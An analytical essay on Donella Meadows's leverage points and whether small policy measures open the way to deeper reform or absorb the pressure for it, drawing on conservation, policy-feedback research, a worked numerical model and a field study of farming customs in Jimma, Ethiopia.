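# Chains of leverage: whether small interventions in complex systems lead to deeper change or prevent it

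## Shallow and deep interventions, and the two claims about how they connect

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small intervention can change the behaviour of the whole. The term belongs to systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system, such as a company, a city, an economy or a lake, affect one another over time. Systems analysts rank leverage points by how much they can change the system. Changing a tax rate ranks near the bottom, and changing what people think a fair tax would be ranks near the top.

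Most of what governments do ranks near the bottom, and the ranking does not settle whether a modest measure helps bring about a stronger one or satisfies just enough people that the stronger one never comes. Anyone choosing between a small step now and a large one later faces this question, in conservation, climate policy and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence.

### Twelve places to intervene

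Donella Meadows, an American systems analyst who trained under the engineer Jay Forrester at MIT, wrote the best-known ranking. By her own account, she wrote it on a flip chart, somewhat irritated, during a meeting about the new global trade regime of the 1990s. The safeguards under discussion were small adjustments to numbers and weak corrective mechanisms, which she thought puny compared with the system the negotiators were building. She published the list in the magazine *Whole Earth* in the winter of 1997, in an essay that Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted. The list had nine items, counted down from nine to one, plus a tenth that she numbered zero.

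In 1999 Meadows published a revised list of twelve leverage points. She gave buffer size and delay length their own entries, having discussed them under other items in 1997, and renumbered item zero as number one.

In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017) sorted the twelve leverage points into four groups of three, ordered from shallow to deep.

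| Depth | Places to intervene, with Meadows's numbers of 1999 (12 is the weakest) |
| --- | --- |
| Parameters | 12: numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards. 11: the size of buffers. 10: the physical layout of stocks and flows |
| Feedbacks | 9: the length of delays. 8: the strength of self-correcting loops. 7: the strength of self-reinforcing loops |
| Design | 6: who gets which information. 5: the rules. 4: the power of the system to change its own structure |
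| Intent | 3: the goals. 2: the outlook from which the goals come. 1: the ability to step outside any one outlook |

Politicians argue mostly about parameters. Meadows guessed that about 95 percent of attention goes to numbers, but she thought they rarely change how a system behaves. She wrote that capping campaign contributions doesn't clean up politics, whatever the cap. The physical layout of a system belongs in this group too. Her example was Hungary's road network, which sent cross-country traffic through central Budapest, so traffic lights and speed limits could do little about the city's congestion and air pollution.

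Feedback loops can be self-correcting or self-reinforcing. A thermostat and furnace form a self-correcting loop, in which the thermostat detects when the room drifts from a target temperature and the furnace responds. Compound interest is self-reinforcing, since more money earns more interest. Meadows thought that slowing a self-reinforcing loop usually does more good than strengthening the loops that hold it in check, much as slowing down is better for a speeding driver than getting better brakes.

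Design covers structure, rules and information, or, in the wording that *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* takes from Abson and colleagues, the social structures and institutions that manage feedbacks and parameters. One of Meadows's examples is a United States requirement of 1986 that factories report their hazardous air emissions to the public. It set no limits and no fines, and by 1990 emissions had fallen by 40 percent. (She gave no comparison with factories outside the requirement, so the figure can't show how much of the fall came from the reporting.)

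Intent is the purpose a system serves in practice and the beliefs behind that purpose. Meadows illustrated its power with Forrester's saying that whatever the tax law is, people will cheat, lobby and carve out exemptions until the actual tax burden matches what society thinks is fair.

The depth of an intervention is how far a change at that place in a system can alter the whole. Cost and political difficulty only roughly follow depth. Rebuilding a road network is slow and expensive, yet it counts as shallow. A disclosure rule counts as deep, although Meadows wrote that adding information flows is usually easier and cheaper than physical rebuilding. At the deepest level, she wrote, one person's outlook can change in a millisecond, but whole societies resist a challenge to their outlook harder than anything else.

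Meadows called her ranked list a work in progress. In her closing caveats of 1997, she described it as tentative, its order as "slithery", and every item as having exceptions. The list condenses decades of modelling by many people, but she did not derive the order from a data set, and nobody could check it the way they would check a measurement. Södertörn University's summary of the 2017 paper expresses a similar reservation about the four groups, describing much of the article as claims for further research more than verified facts about systems.

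*Stop Using Leverage Points*, a newsletter essay by an admirer of Meadows's work, objects that the lever is a metaphor from Newtonian physics, applied to systems that do not follow Newtonian logic. This matters for the order of interventions because people who have lived through one reform respond differently to the next, whereas a lever gives the same result on every push.

### One example at four depths

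Ives, Abson and colleagues (2018), in *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability*, illustrate most of the scheme with examples from nature conservation. The share of a country's land under protection is a parameter. Whether other species have a right to persist is a matter of design. Whether the society aims to exploit nature or to respect it is a matter of intent. They give no example for feedbacks, but one would be a standing arrangement to create new reserves when a species' numbers fall.

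Suppose a government raises the share of land it protects from 10 to 15 percent. Ives and colleagues regard measures like this as crucial, and they also hold that a society's ability to raise the share depends on its design and goals. This makes sense because where the law treats land as a resource for its owner, the government has to buy each additional hectare or fight for it politically. It will tend to start with land that nobody else wants, and the share will stop rising once the remaining land has serious competing uses.

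A change of design, by contrast, could give species a legal right to persist. A court could then order a reserve whatever the official target was, which would change the protected share. This is the usual argument for deep interventions. Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues (2025), in *‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential*, even write that changes in design and intent automatically affect feedbacks and parameters.

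"Automatically" seems too strong. A right does not stop the bulldozers if no agency enforces it and no budget supports it. Similarly, Forrester's remark about taxes describes a rule that loses its effect because the outlook behind it has not changed. So a deep change may need shallow ones to carry it out, and a shallow change may need a deep one before it can have much effect. *Leverage points to foster human–nature connectedness in cultural landscapes* describes strong interactions of this sort in farming regions. The researchers treat small-scale agriculture as a set of shallow things like land use and crop rotation, and say the system's design and intent limit how far farmers can practise it sustainably. They base this on their own field studies and their experience of living and working in such places, which is good evidence that the shallow and deep levels interact but weaker evidence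 about which changes first.

### Meadows's exception for numbers

Meadows ranked numbers last on her list of leverage points, with one exception. A number gains leverage, she wrote, when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list. Her examples were interest rates and birth rates, which control the strength of self-reinforcing loops.

Her most detailed case comes from Forrester's world model, a computer simulation of population, industry and resources that he built for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. Gradually raising one number in the model, the growth rate of capital, changes the kind of behaviour it produces. The economy grows exponentially until one more tiny increase makes it oscillate. A further small increase gives the oscillation a double beat, and the next makes it chaotic.

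In a simpler version of the conservation example, a species needs a certain area of habitat to sustain itself. While the protected land is smaller than that, deaths exceed births, and each added hectare only slows the decline. Once it is larger, births exceed deaths and the population grows on its own. The percentage point of protected land that crosses this threshold therefore has a greater effect than all the points before it.

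Meadows heavily qualified the exception. She wrote that critical numbers are much rarer than people think, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay away from sensitive ranges. In the world model, the chaotic regime appears only at growth rates that would double the economy within a year. Anyone who defends a small measure because it might cross a threshold should therefore give some reason to believe that a threshold is nearby.

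Meadows's exception makes it conceivable that small reforms lead to large ones, but it doesn't show that they do. In both examples the number sets off a loop that already exists. The equations of the world model and the law that governs the reserve stay the same. For a small reform to lead to a large one, the number would have to change what people want, who has power, or which rules they will accept.

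### The opening claim and the absorption claim

In Abson and colleagues' scheme, influence runs mainly from deep leverage points to shallow ones. Intent shapes design, design determines which feedbacks exist and how strong they are, and all three limit what anyone can do with parameters. But they thought influence could also run the other way. A change in parameters or feedbacks, such as a better understanding of the effects of climate change, might shift the outlook of the people involved and eventually the purpose of the system. They called the interaction between shallow and deep points a crucial gap in knowledge and put it on their research agenda. They also left open whether acting on one leverage point, even a very deep one, achieves as much as acting on several at once.

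In *A Leverage Points Perspective on Sustainability*, Fischer and Riechers (2019) suggest that relatively superficial interventions sometimes pave the way for deeper changes, and at other times need deeper changes before they work. Both claims are plausible, but they offer little guidance for action because Fischer and Riechers state them without the conditions under which each holds. They were arguing for the leverage points perspective as a way of looking at systems, and they saw its usefulness for studying such interactions as one of its advantages.

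The first half of their sentence, called the opening claim here, is that a shallow change can make a later, deeper change more likely. Versions of this claim have become common in the sustainability literature. Riechers and colleagues speak of "shallow to deep change", and use "chain of leverage" for a set of elements at several depths, and at several levels of government, that reinforce one another. In *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the United Nations' development goals, Allen and Malekpour (2023) conclude that well-designed interventions in a well-chosen order can build political support and pave the way for decisive policy. They also relay a warning that efforts may stall if nobody attends to goals and beliefs.

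The absorption claim is that a shallow change relieves the pressure that would have produced a deeper one. Neither half of Fischer and Riechers's sentence covers this case, which worries critics of small measures. Suppose a campaign for the legal standing of species is gaining ground when the government announces its 15 percent target. Newspapers report that the problem is under control, donors move on, the bill's sponsors lose interest, and the species keep declining at nearly the old rate. The target is weak, but it does harm here only because it also weakens the campaign. If the campaign had stayed at full strength, the only loss would have been the resources spent on the target.

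Absorption means that the pressure falls by more than the problem does. If the new reserves save the species, the campaign may fade because its members got what they wanted, and that doesn't count as absorption.

Both claims compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let p₁ be the probability that the deeper change arrives within, say, twenty years if the government adopts the shallow measure, and p₀ the probability if it does not. The claim that shallow measures open the way to deeper change holds when p₁ is greater than p₀, while p₁ is less than p₀ if absorption is the main effect. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same country at the same time, so single cases can't easily settle the dispute.

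When a country adopts a small measure and later a large one, its history fits both claims, because the large measure might have come ten years sooner without the small one. The same is true when no large measure follows, because the small one may still have raised the chance of a large one from 5 percent to 20.

Comparing many countries helps, but other differences between them can bias the result. If ten of forty countries that set a reserve target later gave species legal standing, compared with four of forty that set none, targets would seem to open the way to deeper change. But the countries that set targets may have had stronger conservation movements from the start, which could have produced both reforms. The bias can also run the other way, if governments set targets mainly where powerful landowners have already made legal standing impossible.

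Researchers can test the two claims by comparing systems that were alike beforehand, with the same pressure for the deeper change, where something unrelated to that pressure decided which of them got the shallow measure. Experimenters can assign the measure at random, while historians have to look for accidents, such as a bill that failed by one vote. Researchers can also track support for the deeper change among the people who had been pushing for it. If absorption is at work, their support should drop soon after the shallow measure arrives, while the problem is still there. If opening is at work, their support should hold or grow, or they should gain allies, money or legal powers they lacked before.

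Watching the supporters also helps distinguish absorption from backlash. Allen and Malekpour note that some countries legislated carbon prices or mandatory emission targets and then repealed them after strong lobbying by powerful interests. A measure that provokes its opponents can lower p₁ just as absorption does, even if its supporters remain as determined as ever. The remedy would also differ, because a government that fears backlash might start smaller, while one that fears absorption might refuse to start small at all.

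The size of p₀ matters as much as the direction of the effect. If the deeper change was very unlikely to begin with, there is hardly any pressure for a small measure to absorb, so the measure risks little. Absorption is a serious danger only if the deeper change had a realistic chance, and the people deciding usually disagree about whether it did.

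## How a small change could lead to a deeper one, or prevent it

A shallow measure can make a deeper one more or less likely only by first changing something else, such as who has organised, what officials know how to do, how difficult a repeal would be, or what people think is still wrong. Political scientists call the influence of existing policies on later politics policy feedback. This reverses the usual explanation, in which voters, parties and interest groups produce policies. Policy feedback is the best theoretical support for the opening claim, but some of the same processes can entrench a weak measure.

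In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review of this research, Pierson (1993) distinguished two ways policies influence people. Policies give them resources and incentives, such as money, legal authority or a reason to organise. They also affect how people interpret events, including which problems look solvable and which solutions look normal.

### Beneficiaries and opponents

In the best-known mechanism, a group that gains from a measure organises to protect the gain, and can then use that organisation to demand more. Pierson takes an example from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's history of pensions for American Civil War veterans. After lawmakers first made the pensions more generous, veterans organised and pressed for further improvements.

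The pensions grew through their beneficiaries, but a larger pension is still only a change of parameters. The deeper change would have been a general federal role in social welfare, which the pensions seem to have hindered. Middle-class reformers, who might otherwise have promoted that role, saw the pensions as a scandalous case of patronage, and the lesson they drew helped hold back large federal social programmes until the New Deal of the 1930s.

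The design of a measure affects which groups it mobilises. In the 1930s, Sweden's Social Democrats supported farm prices in a way that appealed to small farmers, and this helped strengthen an alliance between farmers and workers. American farm policy in the same decade mobilised richer farmers instead. Their organisation, the Farm Bureau, became influential in Congress and often joined conservatives in opposing urban programmes.

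Feedback may matter most where few interest groups exist yet, because a small early advantage tends to grow. Pierson's example is the American women's movement, which had few organisations in the early 1960s. The federal government's initiatives were weak, but they included a network of state commissions that subsidised communication within the movement, and this affected how its groups developed.

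Reforms can also lead their opponents to organise. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which made executives in different businesses aware of what they had in common. David Vogel's history of the period, which Pierson draws on, links those laws to the formation of some cross-industry lobbies and the revival of others, including the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. A measure aimed at one industry would presumably have provoked a narrower response.

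Pierson called the evidence illustrative and wrote that nobody knew how common these effects were or under what circumstances to expect them. Part of the difficulty is how researchers find their cases. Someone who starts from a large programme and traces it back to a small one will probably find feedback, but will never come across the small programmes that stayed small.

### Staff, skills and legal powers

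One measure can also make the next cheaper to introduce. Suppose a government sets a 15 percent target for protected land and hires people to meet it. They survey the species, map the land and learn how to negotiate with its owners. A later law giving species legal standing would need much of the same information and some of the same people.

This is plausible, but Pierson thought that the effect on what governments are able to do was the least well established of all the kinds of feedback he reviewed. The examples also suggest that such capacity is rather specialised, with an earlier programme making one kind of next step easier but not others. When the Great Depression came, Sweden's existing system of public works helped its officials move to Keynesian policy (government spending to raise employment). Britain's administration had been built for unemployment insurance, so it could easily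 extend benefits but was poorly suited to creating jobs.

On that evidence, for a shallow measure to lead to a deeper one, it has to build up the staff and data that the deeper measure needs. For example, a team that buys land for reserves knows a lot about land prices, but that knowledge may be of little use in court.

Legal powers can survive for a long time without anyone using them. Levin, Cashore and colleagues give the example of a provision, which they place in the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, that required federal agencies to keep species viable on federal land. It changed forest policy in the Pacific Northwest only in the 1990s. Anyone judging it after ten years would have concluded that it had led to nothing.

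### Making reversal expensive

None of this helps if the next government repeals the measure. In path-dependent processes, early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains path dependence through increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes further steps in the same direction more attractive.

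The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Once manufacturers had built factories for it and typists had learned it, rival layouts could not catch on, even those their advocates considered more efficient. The economist Brian Arthur listed the conditions that make this likely: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, benefits from doing what others do, and an expectation that one option will win.

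Public pensions are a political example of this. The American system pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions. A switch to private savings would require current workers to pay for their parents' retirement while saving for their own, and Pierson thinks this partly explains why Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. In Britain, alternating governments had never let a mature earnings-related scheme develop, so the double payment was a much smaller problem, and Margaret Thatcher managed a major shift to private provision.

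Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, propose deliberately creating path dependence. They define a super wicked problem as one where time is running out, the people trying to solve it are also causing it, no central authority is strong enough to deal with it, and governments put off action even when they know delay will be worse. Climate change is their main example. They compare creating path dependence to a smoker paying someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday.

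They ask what would make a proposed measure immediately hard to reverse, what would entrench its support over time, and what would bring in new supporters. They think the second and third are essential, while immediate irreversibility only gives the measure more time. Cashore later described the aim as finding policy levers that are, in the words of the International Public Policy Association, "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse".

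Levin and colleagues prefer this approach to a single large reform because large reforms usually lack support, and the few that pass can cause a shock that derails them. But they distinguish classic incrementalism, in which small changes go back and forth and the problem stays about where it was, from progressive incrementalism, in which the changes accumulate in one direction. The two kinds of step may look identical when a government takes them, but they differ in whether anything stops the next government from reversing them.

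Their best-documented case should worry anyone who wants to use the method, because a small change made a deeper one, universal public insurance, harder to introduce at each stage. In the 1930s the US government exempted prepaid hospital plans, such as those that became Blue Cross, from tax. Members liked the benefit, so it soon became difficult to withdraw. Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to work with private insurance, and colleges trained people to administer it. Workers without cover saw what others had and asked for the same. Blue Cross grew from 600,000 members in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and more than 15 million by 1945.

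A minor tax provision thus met every condition in the opening claim, with growing benefits, trained staff and a widening group of supporters, but it made deep reform less likely. Levin and colleagues respond that policy makers can start such processes deliberately. They may be right, but a small measure with enormous unintended effects is weak evidence that governments can produce such effects on purpose.

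### Small wins

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, gave the opening claim a psychological basis in *Small Wins* (1984). He thought that describing a social problem as enormous makes people agitated or helpless, and therefore worse at solving it. He recommended small wins instead, each "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance".

In his account, one win makes another more likely because new allies bring new solutions, old opponents change their habits, and resources flow towards winners. People can then attempt something slightly larger. They also learn from each attempt where resistance is weaker than expected.

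Weick's main political example is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Ruckelshaus had a mandate to clean up the whole environment, but he set most of it aside, found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him act against cities over water pollution, and announced five lawsuits on the agency's first day. Weick attributes a long series of later successes to this start. The account comes from a management writer, Tom Peters, and doesn't cover how the agency would have done with a broader opening.

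Small wins also protect gains against interruption. Weick borrows a fable about counting a thousand sheets of paper, in which every interruption makes you lose count. If you count them in one sequence, you may have to recount as many as 999 sheets. If you put them into stacks of a hundred, you have to recount at most nine finished stacks and 99 loose sheets, or 108 items in all. In politics the interruption might be a change of administration, which can undo a half-finished grand reform but leaves a completed small one in place.

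Weick described small wins as scattered and opportunistic, with each one changing the situation in which people attempt the next. The wins may share a general direction, but it becomes clear only in retrospect, and Weick did not claim that anyone could plan a route from them to a large win. His theory is therefore less useful than its popularity suggests for policy sequencing, which means adopting measures in an order meant to make stricter ones feasible later.

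Using small wins to change a system's intent has another difficulty. Weick argued that small wins are politically easy partly because they leave basic values unchallenged, so people can accept the outcome while disagreeing about the goal behind it. This is a good reason to expect more small wins, but it is also some reason to doubt that they will add up to a change of goals, since the next one will again be easiest where nobody's values are at stake.

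Weick compares two feminist campaigns and finds that removing sexist words from English went better than winning the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights regardless of sex. He counts this in favour of small wins, but he gives no evidence that the change in language brought the amendment any closer, so the comparison does not show whether a small change leads to a deeper one.

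Weick's industrial evidence has a similar gap. In a study of five DuPont rayon plants between 1929 and 1960, minor technical changes accounted for over two thirds of the fall in production costs. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, the number of minor improvements had dropped almost to zero. Weick mentions that the small innovations may have depended on earlier large ones. If so, small changes can produce most of the savings and still run out unless someone makes another major change.

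### Shifting the burden

Systems analysts have a standard picture of absorption, which the American management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden". He included it in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) among his archetypes, patterns of loops that recur in many different systems.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* gives the example of an insurance company, Southeast Mutual. A local branch receives a claim too complicated for its staff, so the central office sends a team of experts. This makes sense because such claims are rare and a team in every branch would cost too much. But over time the branch's most talented people leave for places where they can do interesting work, and the branch needs the experts more and more often.

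Two self-correcting loops act on the same symptom, the pile of difficult claims. In the fast loop, the pile grows, the branch calls the experts, and the pile shrinks. In the slow loop, the growing pile puts pressure on managers to train their own staff, who later shrink it. Since the fast loop works first, it removes the pressure to train. A third loop reinforces itself. The more often the experts come, the less the local staff learn and the fewer claims they can handle, so the branch calls the experts even more often.

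Meadows described the same trap in *Thinking in Systems* as "shifting the burden to the intervenor", and treated addiction as a form of it. She stressed the third loop, in which the system's ability to look after itself weakens as the outside help grows, so stopping the help becomes harder over time.

In the conservation example, the symptom is public alarm about disappearing species. The reserve target belongs to the fast loop and legal standing to the slow one, because legal standing would calm the alarm only by reducing the disappearances. The third loop operates within the campaign if its lawyers take jobs managing reserves and nobody is left who could draft the bill.

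The second and third loops lead to different outcomes. If the target has only diverted the pressure, the pressure will return when people notice that species are still declining, and the reform will come late. If the campaign has also lost its staff and donors, the alarm can return in full with no one able to use it to push for reform. A government that wanted to keep deeper reform possible could guard against the second outcome fairly cheaply, for example by funding the legal work alongside the reserves.

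The archetype assumes that people can tell the quick fix from the fundamental solution. The difference is often unclear, as The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden Revisited* acknowledges, because each search for a problem's cause turns up further layers. Someone who blames property law would see legal standing as the fundamental solution, while someone who blames society's outlook would see it as a quick fix. Anyone who rejects every measure that leaves a deeper cause in place will therefore end up rejecting all measures.

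### False belief, pre-emption and vested interests

Absorption can also work through mistaken beliefs. A fix that treats only symptoms can make conditions seem to improve while the underlying problem gets worse, and slow deterioration is easy to miss. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden* gives the example of businesses that would raise the alarm over a sudden 5 percent drop in market share but quietly adapt to losing 0.5 percent a year for ten years. A reserve target that slows a decline may have the same effect on the public, even when every official statement about it is accurate.

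Levin and colleagues say governments tend to postpone hard choices by announcing commitments to cut emissions that have little or no immediate effect. An early measure can also persuade people that the problem has no solution. Levin and colleagues cite research on California's early wind subsidies, which supported cheap, poorly performing turbines and reinforced the belief that alternative energy was unreliable.

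Pre-emption occurs when a rule or voluntary scheme blocks or displaces stricter rules by another authority. It does not require anyone's beliefs to change. Suppose the national law that sets the 15 percent target also forbids provinces to demand more. A province could not then adopt a stricter rule even if 70 percent of its voters wanted one. Polls would show no fall in support, so research that looks only for crowding out, in which the weak measure reduces support for the strong one, would miss the effect.

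A voluntary scheme can gently displace a law. Levin and colleagues report that environmental groups saw voluntary climate registries as a first step towards mandatory reporting, while companies joined partly to get credit for early action under future rules. If reporting never becomes mandatory, a company can still point to its registration as evidence that it is doing its part.

In the last mechanism, those who benefit from a measure come to oppose its extension. BP and Shell were early supporters of emissions trading and helped influence its design. Both later lobbied the British government against a proposed European fuel rule that would have penalised oil from Canada's tar sands. Their stake in emissions trading did not make them supporters of climate policy in general.

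Levin and colleagues observe that most efforts to entrench a coalition seem to make it harder to expand. The worst case is a benefit that lasts only while others don't have it. If a few landowners earn a premium price for protecting wildlife, a law requiring everyone to do so would eliminate the premium, giving the most responsible landowners a reason to oppose it. Financial firms that trade carbon permits, by contrast, would benefit from a larger market because they would have more to trade. Before adopting a weak measure, it seems worth asking whether its beneficiaries would gain or lose if the strong one passed.

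### A worked example with invented numbers

Opening and absorption can both follow the same measure, and a small calculation shows how they combine. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Let support for a deep reform stand at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose it would stay there if nothing happened. A shallow measure removes 30 percent of it at once, which is 18 points. The measure then builds new support through beneficiaries, staff and small wins. After t years the new support amounts to 30(1 − e^(−t/5)) points. It grows quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling of 30, with about 63 percent of the growth in the first five years. Total support is then

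S(t) = 60 − 18 + 30(1 − e^(−t/5)) = 72 − 30e^(−t/5).

Support starts at 42, gets back to 60 after about 4.6 years, and approaches 72. Whether the measure helped depends on how much support the reform needs.

| Support the reform needs | Reform without the measure | Reform with the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | at once | at once |
| 55 | at once | after about 2.8 years |
| 60 | at once | after about 4.6 years |
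| 65 | never | after about 7.3 years |
| 70 | never | after about 13.5 years |
| 75 | never | never |

If the reform needs between 42 and 60, the measure delays a reform that was already possible. If it needs more than 60 but less than 72, the measure makes possible a reform that would otherwise never have happened. Outside those ranges, the measure makes no difference. Two people could agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about the measure because one thinks the reform needs 55 and the other thinks 65.

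The ceiling on new support matters more than how fast it grows. If new support grew twice as fast, all the waiting times would halve, but a reform that needed 75 points would still never come. If the ceiling were 18 points instead of 30, total support would climb back towards 60 without reaching it, and with a lower ceiling it would level off below 60. Total support would also never get back to 60 if the ceiling stayed at 30 but the measure removed half of the original support instead of 30 percent.

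The calculation leaves out shocks, and deep reforms often pass during them. Suppose the reform needs 65 points of support and a crisis briefly adds 10. Without the measure, support jumps from 60 to 70 and the reform passes. With the measure, a crisis after two years would lift support only to about 62, and the reform would fail. If the crisis came after about 2.8 years or later, the reform would pass with or without the measure. So a shallow measure is riskiest shortly before a crisis, and nobody knows when one will come.

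It also assumes that opponents do not respond. If they organise in response to the measure, and the support that the reform needs rises from 65 by one point a year, support never reaches the required level. The gap is smallest after about nine years, at 7 points.

Finally, the model includes only support and leaves out the harm that people or species suffer in the meantime. Suppose the problem causes 10 units of harm a year without any policy, 8 with the shallow measure and 2 with the reform. If the reform needs support of 55, the delay of 2.8 years causes about 17 extra units of harm, some of which, such as an extinction, may be irreversible. If the reform needs 65, the measure reduces the harm over twenty years from 200 units to about 84. Even if the reform needs 75 and never happens, the measure prevents 40 units of harm over those twenty years.

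## The chains-of-leverage method and the field studies behind it

We can use invented numbers to work out how opening and absorption would combine, but we have to study a real place to learn whether its shallow and deep elements affect one another at all. *Operationalising the leverage points perspective for empirical research* (Riechers, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) asked sustainability researchers to pay special attention to such interactions. In 2025, Riechers and colleagues published a method for mapping them, with a worked example from farming in Ethiopia.

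### Drawing the chains

The method has four steps. Riechers and colleagues first list a system's elements and sort them by depth. An element can be anything that affects how the system behaves, such as the price of fertiliser, a village custom or a ministry's goal. They advise defining each element as specifically as possible, since an abstract one tends to fit several depths.

They then note the highest level of government, from local to national, at which each element operates, and mark the element as dominant, alternative or disruptive. Dominant elements shape the system now. Alternative elements point in another direction but have too little power to change much. Disruptive elements, such as political turmoil, interfere with both.

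The third step is to draw arrows between elements that reinforce one another. The linked elements form a chain of leverage, which is coherent if it has no gaps. In the generic drawing, the dominant chain is coherent. The alternative chain has no element at the level of design, and nothing connects its regional goal to its local one.

The last step is to choose where to intervene. People can create a missing element or link, strengthen a weak chain, weaken the dominant one, or deal with whatever disrupts the system. Riechers and colleagues add that a disruption is sometimes worth using because it can weaken the dominant chain.

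In the conservation example, suppose the alternative chain consists of a public that wants to respect nature, volunteers whose reports of declining species lead to new reserves, and a protected share of 10 percent. The chain has no design, because no law gives species a right to persist, so the map would lead the campaign to focus on the law. But the map doesn't show whether raising the share to 15 percent first would help or hurt, because an arrow shows that two existing elements support each other, and the law doesn't exist yet.

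### Two chains in Jimma zone

Jimma zone is an administrative area in southwestern Ethiopia with about 3 million people. Nearly 90 percent live in the countryside, where subsistence farming is the main livelihood. They grow maize, sorghum, wheat and teff (a small-seeded cereal) to eat, and coffee and khat (a stimulant leaf) to sell.

The national government and the local communities both want a more secure food supply, but they pursue it differently. A series of national plans, beginning in 1995, aims to raise productivity and draw farmers into markets. The communities have older customs for sharing work. Under Dado, households take turns helping each other at the busiest times of the farming year. Dabo is help for any purpose, including building a house, with no duty to return it. Under Diddaro, farmers with adjoining fields agree on what to plant and jointly guard the crops against wild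 animals.

In *A leverage points perspective on institutions for food security* (2021), Jiren, Riechers and colleagues sorted the government's measures and the customs by depth. The 2025 map draws on their work.

| Depth | Government programme (dominant chain) | Customs (alternative chain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Raise farm productivity and link farmers to markets | Cooperation, trust, respect for local knowledge |
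| Design | Farm advisers in every municipality; new official groups of households | Shared labour; joint decisions about crops |
| Parameters | More fertiliser, pesticide and improved seed; more land under cash crops | Indirect effects only, such as timely sowing and fewer crops lost to animals |

Jiren and colleagues listed no intervention at the level of feedbacks, so anyone who wants a complete chain needs other information as well.

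Riechers and colleagues conclude that both chains are coherent, but that the national one is stronger and is eroding the customs. They see the alternative chain as a sign that the system could change. They suggest carrying the customs and the values behind them up to the national level, connecting them with national elements that already support them, and dismantling or rebuilding the national plans.

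The researchers chose Jimma because it had two coherent chains, so the case illustrates the method more than it tests it. They state that they generated no new data. They based the links between elements on their long-term knowledge of the region and sized each element by how influential they judged it to be. The project there ran for six years, so they probably know the area well, but another team with the same notes might draw different arrows.

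The map also involves a judgement about which chain deserves support. Riechers and colleagues think the alternative chain may be more sustainable and fairer in the long run. The farmers gave a more mixed account. Of the households Jiren and colleagues surveyed, 51 percent said their food supply had become more secure over the previous ten years, and 34 percent said it had become less secure. Some of those who saw an improvement credited the government's advisers, improved seed, fertiliser and herbicides, while others credited stronger cooperation among farmers. Weakening the dominant chain would therefore risk losing some of what had helped. Jiren and colleagues concluded, more mildly, that government policy should recognise the customs and that the customs should leave room for modern methods.

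### What 150 households reported

The evidence on the customs comes from a survey in October and November 2018. Jiren and colleagues chose 25 households in each of six municipalities, or 5 to 6 percent of the households there, by picking roofs at random on overhead images. All 150 agreed to take part, because the team had worked with them before. The trend figures are based on what people remembered about the previous ten years.

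| Custom | Households taking part | Perceived trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diddaro | 90 of 150 (60%) | 59 of 129 who answered (46%) saw it increasing |
| Dado | 65 of 150 (43%) | 50 of 142 (35%) saw it declining |
| Dabo | 39 of 150 (26%) | 48 of 142 (34%) saw it declining |

"Eroding" fairly describes Dado and Dabo if one trusts the third of respondents who noticed a decline, but it doesn't describe Diddaro well. Nearly half of those who answered said that Diddaro, the most common of the three customs, was growing.

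Most participants valued it, too. Of the 90 households in Diddaro, 81 said it improved their food security, and 73 said its absence could cause them serious problems.

The survey also measured food security directly, with five questions about the last lean season that ranged from whether households had worried about food to whether they had gone to bed hungry. Each answer scored from 0 (never) to 3 (often), so the total could run from 0 (most secure) to 15 (least secure). The average was 9.7.

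Jiren and colleagues report that households that took part more often in Dado and Dabo tended to be more food secure, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.22. Rho compares the households' rankings by participation and by food security, and runs from −1 to 1. Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so either ranking accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

A high score on the raw scale means hunger, so a positive rho would mean that households which shared more work were hungrier. The published interpretation holds only if the researchers reversed the scale first. Even if they did, shared work may not be the reason those households were better fed, because taking part depended on having land, a large household and labour to offer, all of which also help a household feed itself.

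### Herbicides and shared work

The finding about herbicides matters most for the relation between shallow and deep change. In answers to open questions, respondents linked the growing use of herbicides and insecticides to lower participation in Dado and Dabo. Jiren and colleagues explain that herbicides replaced some farm labour. Weeding takes many people, so a farmer who sprays has less reason to ask neighbours for help or to owe them help in return.

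The amount of herbicide farmers use is a parameter. The labour-sharing customs belong to design, and the trust they maintain belongs to intent. A change at the shallowest depth thus affected the deeper ones, in a way that nobody seems to have wanted. The government was trying to raise yields while also promoting shared labour.

An invented example shows how this could happen to people who never buy herbicide. Ten neighbouring households weed each other's fields in turn, and the job takes at least six households. If four of them buy herbicide and drop out, the other six carry on. The fifth purchase is the same small change in a number as the first four, but it leaves only five households, too few to finish a field. The custom then ends for all ten, including any that can't afford herbicide. If the group also built houses together, that may end as well.

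This outcome doesn't fit the opening claim or the absorption claim very well. Both are about deeper changes that have yet to happen, but in Jimma a shallow change damaged something deep that already existed. A planner who asks only how a measure will affect the next reform could easily overlook such damage.

The evidence is thin, however. It consists of farmers' own explanations, and Jiren and colleagues did not compare households that bought herbicide with those that didn't. The farmers also named other causes, including a shortage of land and oxen and growing individualism. Most importantly, they stressed a change of design above all other causes.

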